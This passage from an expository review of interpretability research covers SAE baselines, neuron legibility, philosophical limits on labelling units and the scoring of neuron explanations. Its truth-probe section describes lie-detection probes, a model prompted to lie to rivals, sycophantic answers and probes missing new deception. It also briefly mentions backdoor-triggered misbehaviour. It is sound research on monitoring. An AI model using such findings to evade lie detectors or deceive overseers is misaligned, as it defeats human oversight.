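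But the features differed. Those from the random models tended to be active on a single word or a handful of words at every depth, while those from the trained models were active on a wider range of words in later layers, as expected if the layers were building up more abstract concepts. A label like "the word 'coffee'" can be accurate even for a feature in a random network. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is much harder to explain by chance, because nothing in a random network would link a photograph of the bridge to a Japanese sentence about it.

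Some studies have found clearer differences between trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues note that Bricken and colleagues could tell trained one-layer models from random ones by their scores. Heap and colleagues also found a wider gap in the smaller Pythia models. An earlier study of chess-playing networks found that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. The scores seem to overlap most for large models processing ordinary text, which is where people most want to use SAEs.

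Heap and colleagues randomized the network and trained the SAE normally. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did the reverse, but they first tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features and built each data point from about 20 of them. They then gave four types of SAE the correct number of directions to look for and the correct number to use at a time. Three rebuilt the data fairly well, accounting for about 67% of its variance, but found almost none of the true features. One of these three learned directions close to only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, which uses a fixed number of active features for each input, found 99.9%.

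In real text, some features are common and others are very rare. When Korznikov and colleagues built this imbalance into their data, TopK found 43% of the features and the other SAE types found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. Every type still accounted for 71% of the variance. An auditor may be looking for a rare concept, and good reconstruction is not evidence that the SAE has found it.

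Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues tested whether restricting what SAEs could learn would lower their scores. In one version, the feature directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, the directions could move only a little, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with where they started (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). In a third, the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature stayed random. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 when the researchers used single features to identify known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 when the researchers used features to edit specific facts.

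The version with a little freedom, which matched the normal SAEs on interpretability, is less random than it sounds, because it had plenty of room to learn. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can also reach 0.6 with a direction at right angles to that starting point. By comparison, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02 in the model used most, which has 2,304 numbers in each activation vector. The result still weakens the case for treating a high average score as proof that an SAE has found a model's own concepts. It doesn't settle whether a particular feature is real, which has to be tested for each feature against a baseline.

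### The dispute over single neurons

Single neurons scored poorly in early tests of interpretability. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the median neuron got 0 points out of 14, and an automated study at OpenAI in the same year judged about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI study and co-wrote *Zoom In*, now argues that neurons are mostly legible after all and that superposition was a misreading of the evidence. The argument appears in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published in October 2026 by the AI startup Goodfire.

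Part of the case against superposition as the cause of hard-to-interpret neurons comes from InceptionV1, an image network with a well-known neuron that responds to both cats and cars. Its last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He then trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. If superposition were the cause, the smallest versions should have had many neurons that respond to unrelated things, because they had the fewest neurons to represent everything. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had a neuron for each kind.

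Cammarata reports preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B. The audits treat a neuron's strongly positive and strongly negative activations as separate "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main function, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata thinks the offshoots come from the way neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

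He acknowledges that these numbers are imprecise, because they depend on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it, on the layer, and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Tools can also make a neuron look less coherent than it is. Some of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated activity came from predicting that the next word would be "boat". In smaller sets that he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, he estimates that closer to 97% of poles aren't arbitrary mixtures.

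Counting poles somewhat overstates how well neurons match single concepts, because a neuron that responds to sailing at one end and tax law at the other has two clean poles but needs two labels. "Related" is also a loose criterion, since an auditor determined to find a connection between two topics usually can. The 90% would be more informative alongside the same auditor's score for random directions. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on another Qwen model, does include such baselines. It groups each neuron's activity by what the neuron does in the computation, and finds that most neurons have a single group or one that far outweighs the rest. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

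Their paper also reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, which suggests that the strong, legible activations account for most of the model's predictive performance. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated this test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but many more of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number needed for each word or piece of a word rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each neuron is easy to describe, nobody can read 286,000 descriptions per word. The post does not test the 90% figure, though its author plans to.

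The best independent support for Cammarata comes from studying how neurons affect the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found a neuron in a Llama model that is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. In both cases, the neuron pushes the model toward the word "John", although judged by its inputs alone it would be a textbook case of polysemanticity. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that facts are usually spread over many neurons, so an interpretable neuron is often only one of several that carry a fact.

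*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, quotes three other researchers who were less impressed. Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks it gives the public an unrealistic impression, since researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the top models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the big picture much.

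A neuron can also detect a single feature that doesn't match any concept people use. According to the same summary, Cammarata now believes that the cat and car neuron detects a V shape common to both. If so, the neuron responds to one feature, but labeling it "cat" would still be wrong. "John, whether a Gospel writer or a password cracker" is also not an ordinary human concept.

The new work is still a good reason to check a model's neurons for a candidate before training an SAE, since the neurons need no extra training and the SAE may add its own errors. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested single neurons as detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so anyone who already has many labelled examples will probably do better with a direction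 fitted to them.

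## Why examples do not settle what a unit means

A unit that scores above every baseline responds to something in its inputs, but its name is still a guess based on examples. Network Dissection uses images with outlined objects. Researchers build a concept vector from two sets of pictures, and they label an SAE feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Each set of examples is finite, so more than one concept fits it.

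If two concepts sort every example in a set the same way, any score that compares a unit's activity with that sorting will be the same for both. For example, if the airplanes in a collection of pictures are exactly the shiny tubes, the labels "airplane" and "shiny tube" get the same score, and adding a million more pictures of the same kind won't change that. Räz argues that an experimenter only ever has part of a concept's extension (the set of things it applies to), which underdetermines its meaning. He supports this with two arguments from philosophy.

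### Rabbits and short lists

In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagines a linguist learning an unknown language. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But the word could also mean "undetached rabbit parts" or "a brief stage in the life of a rabbit", because these are present whenever a rabbit is. Räz finds the same difficulty when a person looks at the part of a picture where a unit is active and decides that that part shows a plane and not a shiny tube.

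Räz's example is less extreme than Quine's, because a picture of a wooden biplane could distinguish his two labels, whereas no picture can distinguish rabbits from undetached rabbit parts. Labels that differ only in Quine's way make the same prediction about every input, so the choice between them doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know when a unit will be active. It does matter when the labels agree on the examples used but disagree on other inputs.

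Räz's other argument is Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot", from *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). It objects to the common inference that the best explanation we have is true, since all the explanations we have may be false. Network Dissection picks labels from a fixed list. If the list contains "airplane", "bus" and "bridge" but not "shiny tube", a unit for shiny tubes will get whichever label fits best, probably "airplane". A low score can be a warning of this, and unit 150's 9.0% overlap leaves plenty of room for a better description. Even a perfect score would not prove the label right, because a description missing from the list might fit equally well.

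If the list of concepts is too short, people can inspect the active regions themselves. Räz points out that this brings back Quine's problem, because the viewer then has to supply the meaning.

### Grue and quus

Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) shows why more examples of the same kind do not help. Suppose a thing is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. These emeralds therefore support "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green", but the first claim implies that any emerald not examined before the chosen date is blue, and the second implies that it is green.

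Goodman argued that whether a definition mentions a date depends on the vocabulary one starts with, so the date in the definition of "grue" is no reason to dismiss it. He defined "bleen" as blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise. Goodman thought that we are entitled to prefer "green" because people have used it in many earlier predictions that came true.

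A network does not share that track record. Its design and training determine which patterns it extends to new cases, and English may not have words for those patterns. Grue-like behavior also occurs in practice. Researchers have trained language models to misbehave only when a particular trigger phrase appears. Test inputs without the phrase cannot distinguish "behaves well" from "behaves well unless the trigger appears".

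Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) takes the doubt further. Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57, and define a function called "quus":

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise

This person is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic asks what makes it true that they meant plus all along, and not quus, under which the correct answer is 5. All their earlier sums fit both functions. Goodman's puzzle is about what to expect next, while Kripke's is about whether there is any fact about what someone meant, even if we could look inside their mind. So even if we could see all of a network's weights and activations, we would not automatically know which function it represents.

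A tester can check whether a network computes quus by entering 68 + 57, but the general problem remains. Kripke objected to the idea that meaning plus is being disposed to give the right sums, because people's dispositions are finite and include mistakes. The same is true of networks. If a network adds numbers of up to four digits correctly but gets longer sums increasingly wrong, it might be computing addition with errors or a different function without any. Its outputs are the same either way, so calling some of them errors requires a standard beyond the outputs themselves.

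### Orange basketballs

In an invented example, a network has a unit that someone wants to call "basketball". The test set contains 100 pictures of basketballs, all orange, and 100 pictures of other things, all grey. The unit is active on 95 of the basketballs and 3 of the other things, so its activity matches the label "basketball" on 95 + 97 = 192 of the 200 pictures, or 96%. It matches the label "orange" on the same 192, so this test cannot distinguish between the two labels.

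Two properties, each present or absent, make four kinds of picture, but this set lacks two of them: grey basketballs and orange things that are not balls. The table shows four units that do equally well on the original 200 pictures, and what happens when the tester adds 100 pictures of each missing kind. The middle columns give the number of pictures, out of 100, on which the unit is active.

| Unit | Orange basketballs | Grey basketballs | Orange non-balls | Grey non-balls | "Basketball" is right | "Orange" is right |
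|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 91 | 7 | 3 | 94% | 52% |
| B | 95 | 12 | 88 | 3 | 54% | 92% |
| C | 95 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 74% | 72% |
| D | 95 | 92 | 88 | 3 | 74% | 72% |

The right label for unit A is "basketball", and the right label for unit B is "orange". Units C and D have identical scores for both labels, although they behave in opposite ways on the new pictures. Unit C responds only to things that are both orange and a basketball, while unit D responds to things that are either. Their right labels, "orange basketball" and "orange or a basketball", score 92% and 93%. A tester who looked only at the average for "basketball" would see 74% for both units and might conclude that each is a mediocre basketball unit.

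The averages also depend on how many new pictures the tester adds. If the tester added only 10 of each missing kind, unit B would be active on about 1 of the grey basketballs and 9 of the orange non-balls. The label "basketball" would then be right for 194 of 220 pictures, or 88%, even though the unit responds to color. The tester should therefore report the results for each kind of picture separately.

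A few well-chosen pictures can distinguish between two explanations of a unit better than thousands of ordinary ones. Suppose a unit that detects basketballs would be active on 90% of grey basketballs, and one that detects orange would be active on 10%. One grey basketball that activates the unit multiplies the odds in favor of "basketball" by 9, and three multiply them by 729 if the pictures are independent. An orange basketball that activates the unit leaves the odds unchanged, because activity is equally likely under both hypotheses.

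Unit A has still not shown that it responds to basketballs as such. Grey basketballs have the same pebbled surface and dark curved seams as orange ones, and they often appear near hoops and hands. "Sphere with dark seams" survives every picture in the table, and the tester would have to paint seams on a globe to challenge it. If n properties always occur together in the original set, it fills only 2 of the 2ⁿ possible kinds of picture, and the number of yes-or-no rules that fit it is

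2^(2ⁿ − 2)

For two properties this gives 4 rules, the ones that units A to D follow. For three it gives 64, and for four 16,384. A sensible tester will ignore most of these because they are as contrived as "grue", but it is hard to tell by eye which ones are unnatural for a network.

### Contrast sets and combined methods

The grey basketballs are a contrast set, a collection of examples chosen so that rival concepts no longer occur together. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) uses this kind of contrast to test whether probes that tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones are actually tracking how plausible a sentence is. The two can differ, as in Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but nonsensical. Probes trained on plausible sentences lost an average of only 1.06 percentage points of accuracy on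 implausible ones, and the average change for a single model ranged from a gain of 0.57 points to a loss of 4.34. Plausibility can therefore explain only a small part of what these probes pick up. The comparison doesn't rule out rivals that the contrast set fails to separate from grammaticality, such as how common a sequence of word types is.

Räz suggests making artificial datasets that label both animals and intermediate concepts, such as the animals' body parts and textures. With computer-generated pictures, a tester could vary an airplane's wings, its shine and the tarmac beneath it one at a time. But generated pictures have regularities of their own. If someone makes grey basketballs by recoloring orange ones, the unit may be responding to the edited edges.

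Räz also recommends combining methods, which population biologists call robustness analysis, with the slogan "truth is at the intersection of independent lies". A concept vector depends on a choice of example pictures, while activation maximization depends instead on its own optimization procedure. If both point to "airplane", the result is less likely to be an error peculiar to one of them. Räz accepts that this can't provide absolute confirmation. Both methods study the same network, and if it was trained only on shiny airplanes, it may not distinguish airplanes from shiny tubes. A person who saw a picture of a shiny tube with bars would call it a plane with either method. So agreement between methods helps with errors that one method introduces, but it does little about confusion that comes from the training data.

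### Fixing content by use or by history

Something other than examples may fix what a unit represents. Goldstein and Levinstein explain the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that a state carries the information that something is true if its probability is 1, given the state and certain background conditions. The state represents whatever it carries information about at the end of the learning period, so later mistakes are possible. For example, if only airplanes activated a unit by the end of training, it is an error when a silver bus activates it afterwards. But if only basketballs activated a unit in training and all of them were orange, its activation made it certain that the object was a basketball and that it was orange. Dretske's condition gives no reason to prefer either as what the unit represents.

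Ruth Millikan explains a signal's meaning by what it did for the systems that used it. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, and its ancestors survived because many of those things were flies. On her view, the signal that triggers the snap is about food, because food explains why the response lasted. In Nicholas Shea's related account, content depends on the relations a system exploits and on the tasks that a process such as learning shaped it to perform. Jerry Fodor's objection to theories of this kind is that if all the small dark things around were flies, selection for catching small dark things was also selection for catching flies.

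Fodor's objection has a precise counterpart in neural networks. Two researchers could train networks with the same pictures, the same starting weights and the same labels, coded as 1 and 0, even though one wants to teach "basketball" and the other "orange". Every correction to the weights would be the same, so the finished networks would be too. If the networks' history gives their units different meanings, the difference must come from outside the networks, either from what the researchers intended or from how they would have labelled a grey basketball.

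Some philosophers accept this conclusion. Externalists hold that what a word or thought is about depends partly on the world around the speaker. Hilary Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because other people could tell them apart. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that philosophers should extend externalism to AI systems, after removing the parts of the theory that apply only to humans. On this view, a unit that relies on color could still be about basketballs because of where its training pictures and labels came from.

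That may be the right theory of content, but it makes the label less useful to an auditor. The label "basketball" would be true even though the unit was inactive on most grey basketballs and active on traffic cones. History is even less help with unit 150, because the network learned to sort scenes without airplane labels. The unit lasted because it helped the network recognize places such as airfields, and detecting tarmac might have helped with that too. Theories of content can supply the standard that Kripke's puzzle requires for counting some activations as errors, but predicting activations still requires contrast sets.

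### People manage with underdetermined concepts

In *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, Goedecke observes that similar doubts apply to human minds. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether beliefs correspond to particular things in the brain or are just useful for predicting behavior, but few people think we should stop interpreting one another until that is settled. Even "chair" is hard to define in a way that covers all chairs and nothing else. Goedecke concludes that we should be more willing to say that AI models have concepts, as long as we don't trust a pattern until someone has strengthened or weakened it and seen the model's behavior change.

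This is a good answer to anyone who demands that a label exclude every conceivable rival interpretation, since no human concept would pass that test. But people have similar senses and upbringings, so a child who has seen only orange basketballs will probably extend the word to a grey one, and others will correct her if she does not. A network lacks that shared background, so it may not extend its patterns the way people do. However, a tester can run a network on any number of odd inputs and examine every activation, which nobody can do with a child.

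### The "truth direction" in language models

Many researchers have looked for a direction in a language model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. It could help to detect models that state falsehoods they have the information to avoid. A typical experiment takes a few thousand statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true, and runs each through the model. The probe receives only the activation vector h at the end of the statement, from one layer, after the researcher has subtracted the average vector. Training adjusts a list of weights w so that

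p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h))

is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The list w is then the "truth direction". The problem of the orange basketballs applies to it directly, because the probe learns from the labels, and many properties go along with the label "true".

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested probes of this general kind, though theirs were small neural networks, not single directions. They trained the probes on LLaMA 30b, using statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies, and tested them on a subject left out of training. On scientific facts, the probes were right 81% to 83% of the time. They then negated these statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. A probe that ignored "not" would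 have scored about 18%, since negation reverses every label, so the probes were closer to ignoring "not" than to handling it correctly. Adding the original facts and hundreds of negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to between 53% and 60%.

They concluded that the probes had probably learned a property that only correlates with truth in simple sentences, such as "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" or "true or asserted in textbooks". Expanding the dataset rules out some of these but not others, because researchers can use only statements whose truth is uncontroversial. True statements that are widely doubted would be the most informative, but they are the hardest to label.

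Another method, contrast-consistent search, avoids truth labels altogether. It gives a probe pairs made up of a statement and its negation, and trains it to keep this quantity small:

(1 − p₊ − p₋)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

Here p₊ and p₋ are the probe's outputs for the statement and its negation. The first term requires them to add up to 1, as probabilities should, and the second stops the probe from answering 0.5 every time. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried this, the probes satisfied the formula almost perfectly but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. The probes in the last layer gave an average of 0.97 to sentences without a negation and 0.04 to sentences with one, so they had mostly learned to detect the negation. Consistency could not have singled out truth in any case, because the probability that a statement is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly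 believed, also equals 1.

### Generalization across models, tasks and prompts

Later studies mostly report AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) blamed the failure under negation on the language models, not the probes. Probes trained only on affirmative statements scored above 0.5 on negations for none of the six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. A score above 0.5 only means the probe beat guessing, so this trend doesn't prove that the probes are reliable detectors. Bao and colleagues also trained probes on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. These scored 0.50 to 0.58 on a topic where probes on the trained model scored 1.0, so the signal comes from the model's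 training.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that the choice of layer also matters. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" scored near 0 on negated ones. We would expect this result from a probe that detects whether a city and country belong together, since it would rank the false statement "Paris is not in France" above the true statement "Paris is not in Australia". The same kind of probe handled negation well in the middle layers, so this rival interpretation is much less plausible there. The early layers do not explain the 2023 failure, though, because Levinstein and Herrmann used late layers of an older model.

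The direction for simple facts also changed when Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, becoming almost perpendicular to the direction without the question. A probe trained on claims about how many of two cities are in a country scored 0.57 on harder claims about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city claims scored 0.82, so the information was present but the first probe's direction did not capture it.

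In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found better transfer in the larger Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the others. But they failed on two kinds of lie, scoring about 0.55. In one, the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the researchers counted true statements as lies. On this second kind, a probe for literal truth should have scored near 0 and a probe for doing what the user expects near 1, so these probes tracked neither consistently.

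A probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specialized truth directions coexist, and that poor transfer doesn't prove that a general direction is missing. This is a fair point against some pessimists, but the researchers found the general direction by including the difficult cases in training, and they warn that new kinds of deception may escape even a broadly trained probe.

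Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, applied the logic of the basketball table. They had three small models answer trivia questions, added the word "True" or "False" after each answer, and had a probe judge whether the added word was right. Correct and incorrect answers each appeared equally often with each word, so the probe could not beat chance using only the answer's length or style, or only the added word. On two unfamiliar sets of questions, these probes beat ordinary ones in five of six comparisons. For Gemma-2-2b on one of the sets, the new probe scored 0.74 and the ordinary probe 0.65, although the ordinary probe had been slightly ahead on the original questions. This is what we would expect if ordinary probes rely partly on superficial clues. But the two kinds of probe also read activations at different words,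 which may account for some of the gain, and scores on the less familiar of the two sets were only 0.57 to 0.68.

### Likelihood, coherence and endorsement

The direction might still track something other than truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text, how well it fits with what came before, or whether the model is currently treating it as true.

Probes succeed on negated statements in middle layers, which is evidence against the simple idea that they track how often people write a statement, since hardly anyone writes that Paris is not in Australia. A subtler version of that idea is harder to rule out. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied false claims that historical figures believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Charles Darwin. On a scale where ordinary false statements average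 0 and true ones average 1, these claims scored about 0.38 before the researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B to play the characters and 0.43 afterward. So even before the training, falsehoods that many people once wrote down as fact scored well above ordinary falsehoods. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track likelihood or coherence rather than belief.

Earlier work cited by Poulis and colleagues supports coherence. It found that adding a premise before a statement could change the probe's output for that statement. This evidence is ambiguous because a new premise can also be a good reason to change one's mind.

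For catching lies, the most important rival explanation is that a truth probe tracks what the model endorses rather than what is true. Sturgeon and colleagues tested this with historical characters, comparing false claims that a character would have accepted with equally false claims on the same topics that the character would have rejected. When the model was prompted to play the character, its truth scores held up better for the accepted claims, and this was so for all 15 characters. In *Not One Belief* (2026), a probe was fitted at the start of a conversation and then left unchanged, and its scores followed whichever answer the model, Qwen2.5-7B, kept after the user spoke again. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes truth probes that often classified false facts as true after researchers had implanted them in a model, at least on multiple-choice items. But the probes also gave many of these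 falsehoods high scores in the original model, so the multiple-choice format may partly explain the result.

A change in endorsement may be a change in belief. The two differ when a model asserts something it has reason to think false, as in the flattering answers that Ying and colleagues studied. A probe for endorsement would score near 0.5 in that case, because the model asserts its answer whether or not it is flattering the user. The factual probes did score about 0.5.

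*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) separated truth from the answer that the task calls for, which is closely related to endorsement. The prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1, to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true value and the required answer are always the same, just as every basketball in the first test set was orange. A probe trained only on conversations with allies therefore gets the same labels whether it is meant to detect the true value or the required answer. On conversations with rivals, where the two differ, such a probe scored 0.006 as a truth detector for a version of Gemma-2-9B that always lied to rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth could still be read from them, though an auditor who saw only the first score might have concluded that the model had hidden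 or lost it.

The second probe had about twice as many examples, and since the prompt stated the secret value, it may have just read a copy of the input. Still, the result shows that a score below chance doesn't prove the information is gone. Two other models gave rivals the same answer regardless of the secret value, and in those models, probes trained only on allies scored 0.815 and 0.969 on rivals. The same labels therefore produced a probe that behaved like a truth detector in one model and like the opposite of one in another.

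Which of these rivals a user can tolerate depends on what the probe is for. A probe that tracks likelihood may still be useful for flagging doubtful answers to trivia questions, as long as someone checks it on such questions. A lie detector has to detect when a model's output conflicts with the evidence available to the model, so a probe that tracks endorsement would miss the lies it was built to catch.

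## Testing a label against inputs

Contrast sets help a tester choose between rival labels that someone has already thought of. To find out how good a single label is, the tester has to compare it with the unit's activity over a large number of inputs. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose test inputs that nobody used to write the label.
2. Run them through the network and record the unit's activation on each one.
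3. Have a judge who cannot see the activations decide whether the label applies to each input.
4. Compare the activations with the judgments.

The first step matters because whoever wrote the label looked for something the examples had in common, so the label will fit those examples even if it is wrong. The third step guards against wishful thinking, because a person who knows that unit 150 is highly active on a blurry photograph is more likely to see an airplane in it.

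*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) fits 19 earlier evaluation methods into a scheme like this one. The methods differ in who the judge is and in whether they compare whole inputs, single words or pixels. They also use very different formulas to turn the activations and judgments into a score, and some give wrong labels high scores.

### Simulation scoring

People cannot label and judge hundreds of thousands of units by hand. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, therefore gave both jobs to GPT-4. This is the OpenAI study that Cammarata started, and the neurons belonged to GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller language model. As *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the method, GPT-4 first read passages in which a neuron was active and wrote a short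 explanation of the pattern. Then, using only the explanation, it predicted the neuron's activations in a passage. The score is the correlation between the real activations a and the predicted activations p:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²]

Here i indexes the words or pieces of words, and ā and p̄ are the averages of a and p. A perfect prediction scores 1 and an unrelated one scores about 0. Doubling all the predictions leaves r unchanged, so GPT-4's predictions don't have to match the neuron's scale.

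The SAE feature labeled "references to coffee" was really active on the letters "coff". Suppose its activations on the five words "she drank coffee near coffins" are 0, 0, 6, 0 and 4. A model using the label might predict 0, 0, 8, 0 and 0, which gives a correlation of r = 0.79 with the activations. If the sentence ends in "home" instead of "coffins", and the last activation and prediction are both 0, the correlation is 1. The label is equally wrong in both cases, but the second sentence doesn't reveal the error because its only word containing "coff" is "coffee".

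In its summary of the same title, OpenAI reports that more than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, while the vast majority scored poorly. People wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did. GPT-4's scores improved when it generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation based on how the neuron responded to them. OpenAI warned that even a high-scoring explanation might do very badly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because it only describes a correlation.

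### The pet neuron

Oikarinen and colleagues use six animal pictures to show how a formula can favor the wrong label. The pictures show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron is active on the dogs and the cat, so the right label is "pet".

One way to score a neuron's label is to compute what share of the pictures that activate the neuron fit the label. Suppose two pictures of dogs and one of a cat activate it. "Dog" fits two of the three, and "cat" fits one. "Pet" fits all three, but so does "animal", so a label that is too broad can score as high as the right one.

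Another way to score a label is to take the pictures it fits and compute the share that activate the neuron. "Animal" now scores badly, because only three of the six animals activate it. But both dogs and the only cat activate the neuron, so "dog" and "cat" get the same perfect score as "pet".

Intersection over union (IoU), the measure from Network Dissection, penalizes both kinds of error. For "dog", two pictures both activate the neuron and fit the label, and three do at least one of these, so the IoU is 2/3. For "animal", the counts are three and six, so the IoU is 3/6. Only "pet" scores 1, because it fits exactly the pictures that activate the neuron.

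| Label | Share of active pictures that the label fits | Share of fitting pictures that are active | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/2 = 1 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Cat | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/1 = 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| Pet | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 |
| Animal | 3/3 = 1 | 3/6 = 0.50 | 3/6 = 0.50 |

The two shares are usually called "recall" and "precision", but papers disagree on which is which. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity, so their "recall" is the share of activating inputs that show the concept, and their "precision" is the share of inputs showing the concept that activate the neuron. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat the neuron as a detector of the concept and swap the two terms. "High recall" can therefore mean either that a label is not too narrow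 or that it is not too broad, depending on the paper.

IoU is the same under both conventions. So is the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the two shares:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P and R are precision and recall, and it doesn't matter which is which. "Dog" scores 0.80 and "animal" scores 0.67. F1 and IoU always rank labels in the same order.

### Which measures notice a bad label

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the pet example into two general tests, both starting with a label that fitted a unit well. In the missing-labels test, they randomly erased about half of the judgments that the concept was present, to imitate a label that is too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they randomly added about as many false judgments that the concept was present as there were true ones, to imitate a label that is too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both tests. A measure passed if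 its score fell by more than 0.001 for more than 90% of the units, in real networks and in simulations of ideal units.

Only five of the 18 measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines precision and recall over all possible cut-offs. Most of the others failed because they work badly for rare concepts. Suppose a unit is active on 100 of 10,000 pictures and the label fits exactly those. If the label also wrongly fitted another 100, it would still be right about all the active pictures and 9,800 of the 9,900 inactive ones. Its average success rate on the two groups would be 99.5%, but its IoU would drop from 1 to 0.5.

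Unit 150's balanced accuracy has the opposite weakness. It averages over pictures with and without an airplane rather than over active and inactive ones, so a label can score high even if it is far too narrow. In the invented example, a label that fits only 50 of the 100 active pictures would score 99.7% by this method.

Many studies show people only the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and have them rate how well the label fits. This score did not distinguish "pet" from "animal", and it failed the extra-labels test because extra labels did not lower it for any unit. Simulation scoring, as Bills and colleagues used it, mixes strongly activating passages with random ones, which only partly fixes the problem. Correlation passed both tests on ordinary random samples, but on a half-and-half mixture, extra labels lowered it for only about 60% of real units.

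Passing these tests is a minimum requirement. Oikarinen and colleagues also tried the measures on units whose concepts they already knew, such as the output units of image classifiers. They checked whether right labels scored higher than wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88, but only 0.66 on the mixture of top and random inputs. F1 and IoU scored 0.81, and the one-sided measure they call "precision" scored 0.80 despite failing a sanity check. A measure that fails a check can therefore still do well when the wrong labels are mostly unrelated to the right one.

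### High scores that did not hold up

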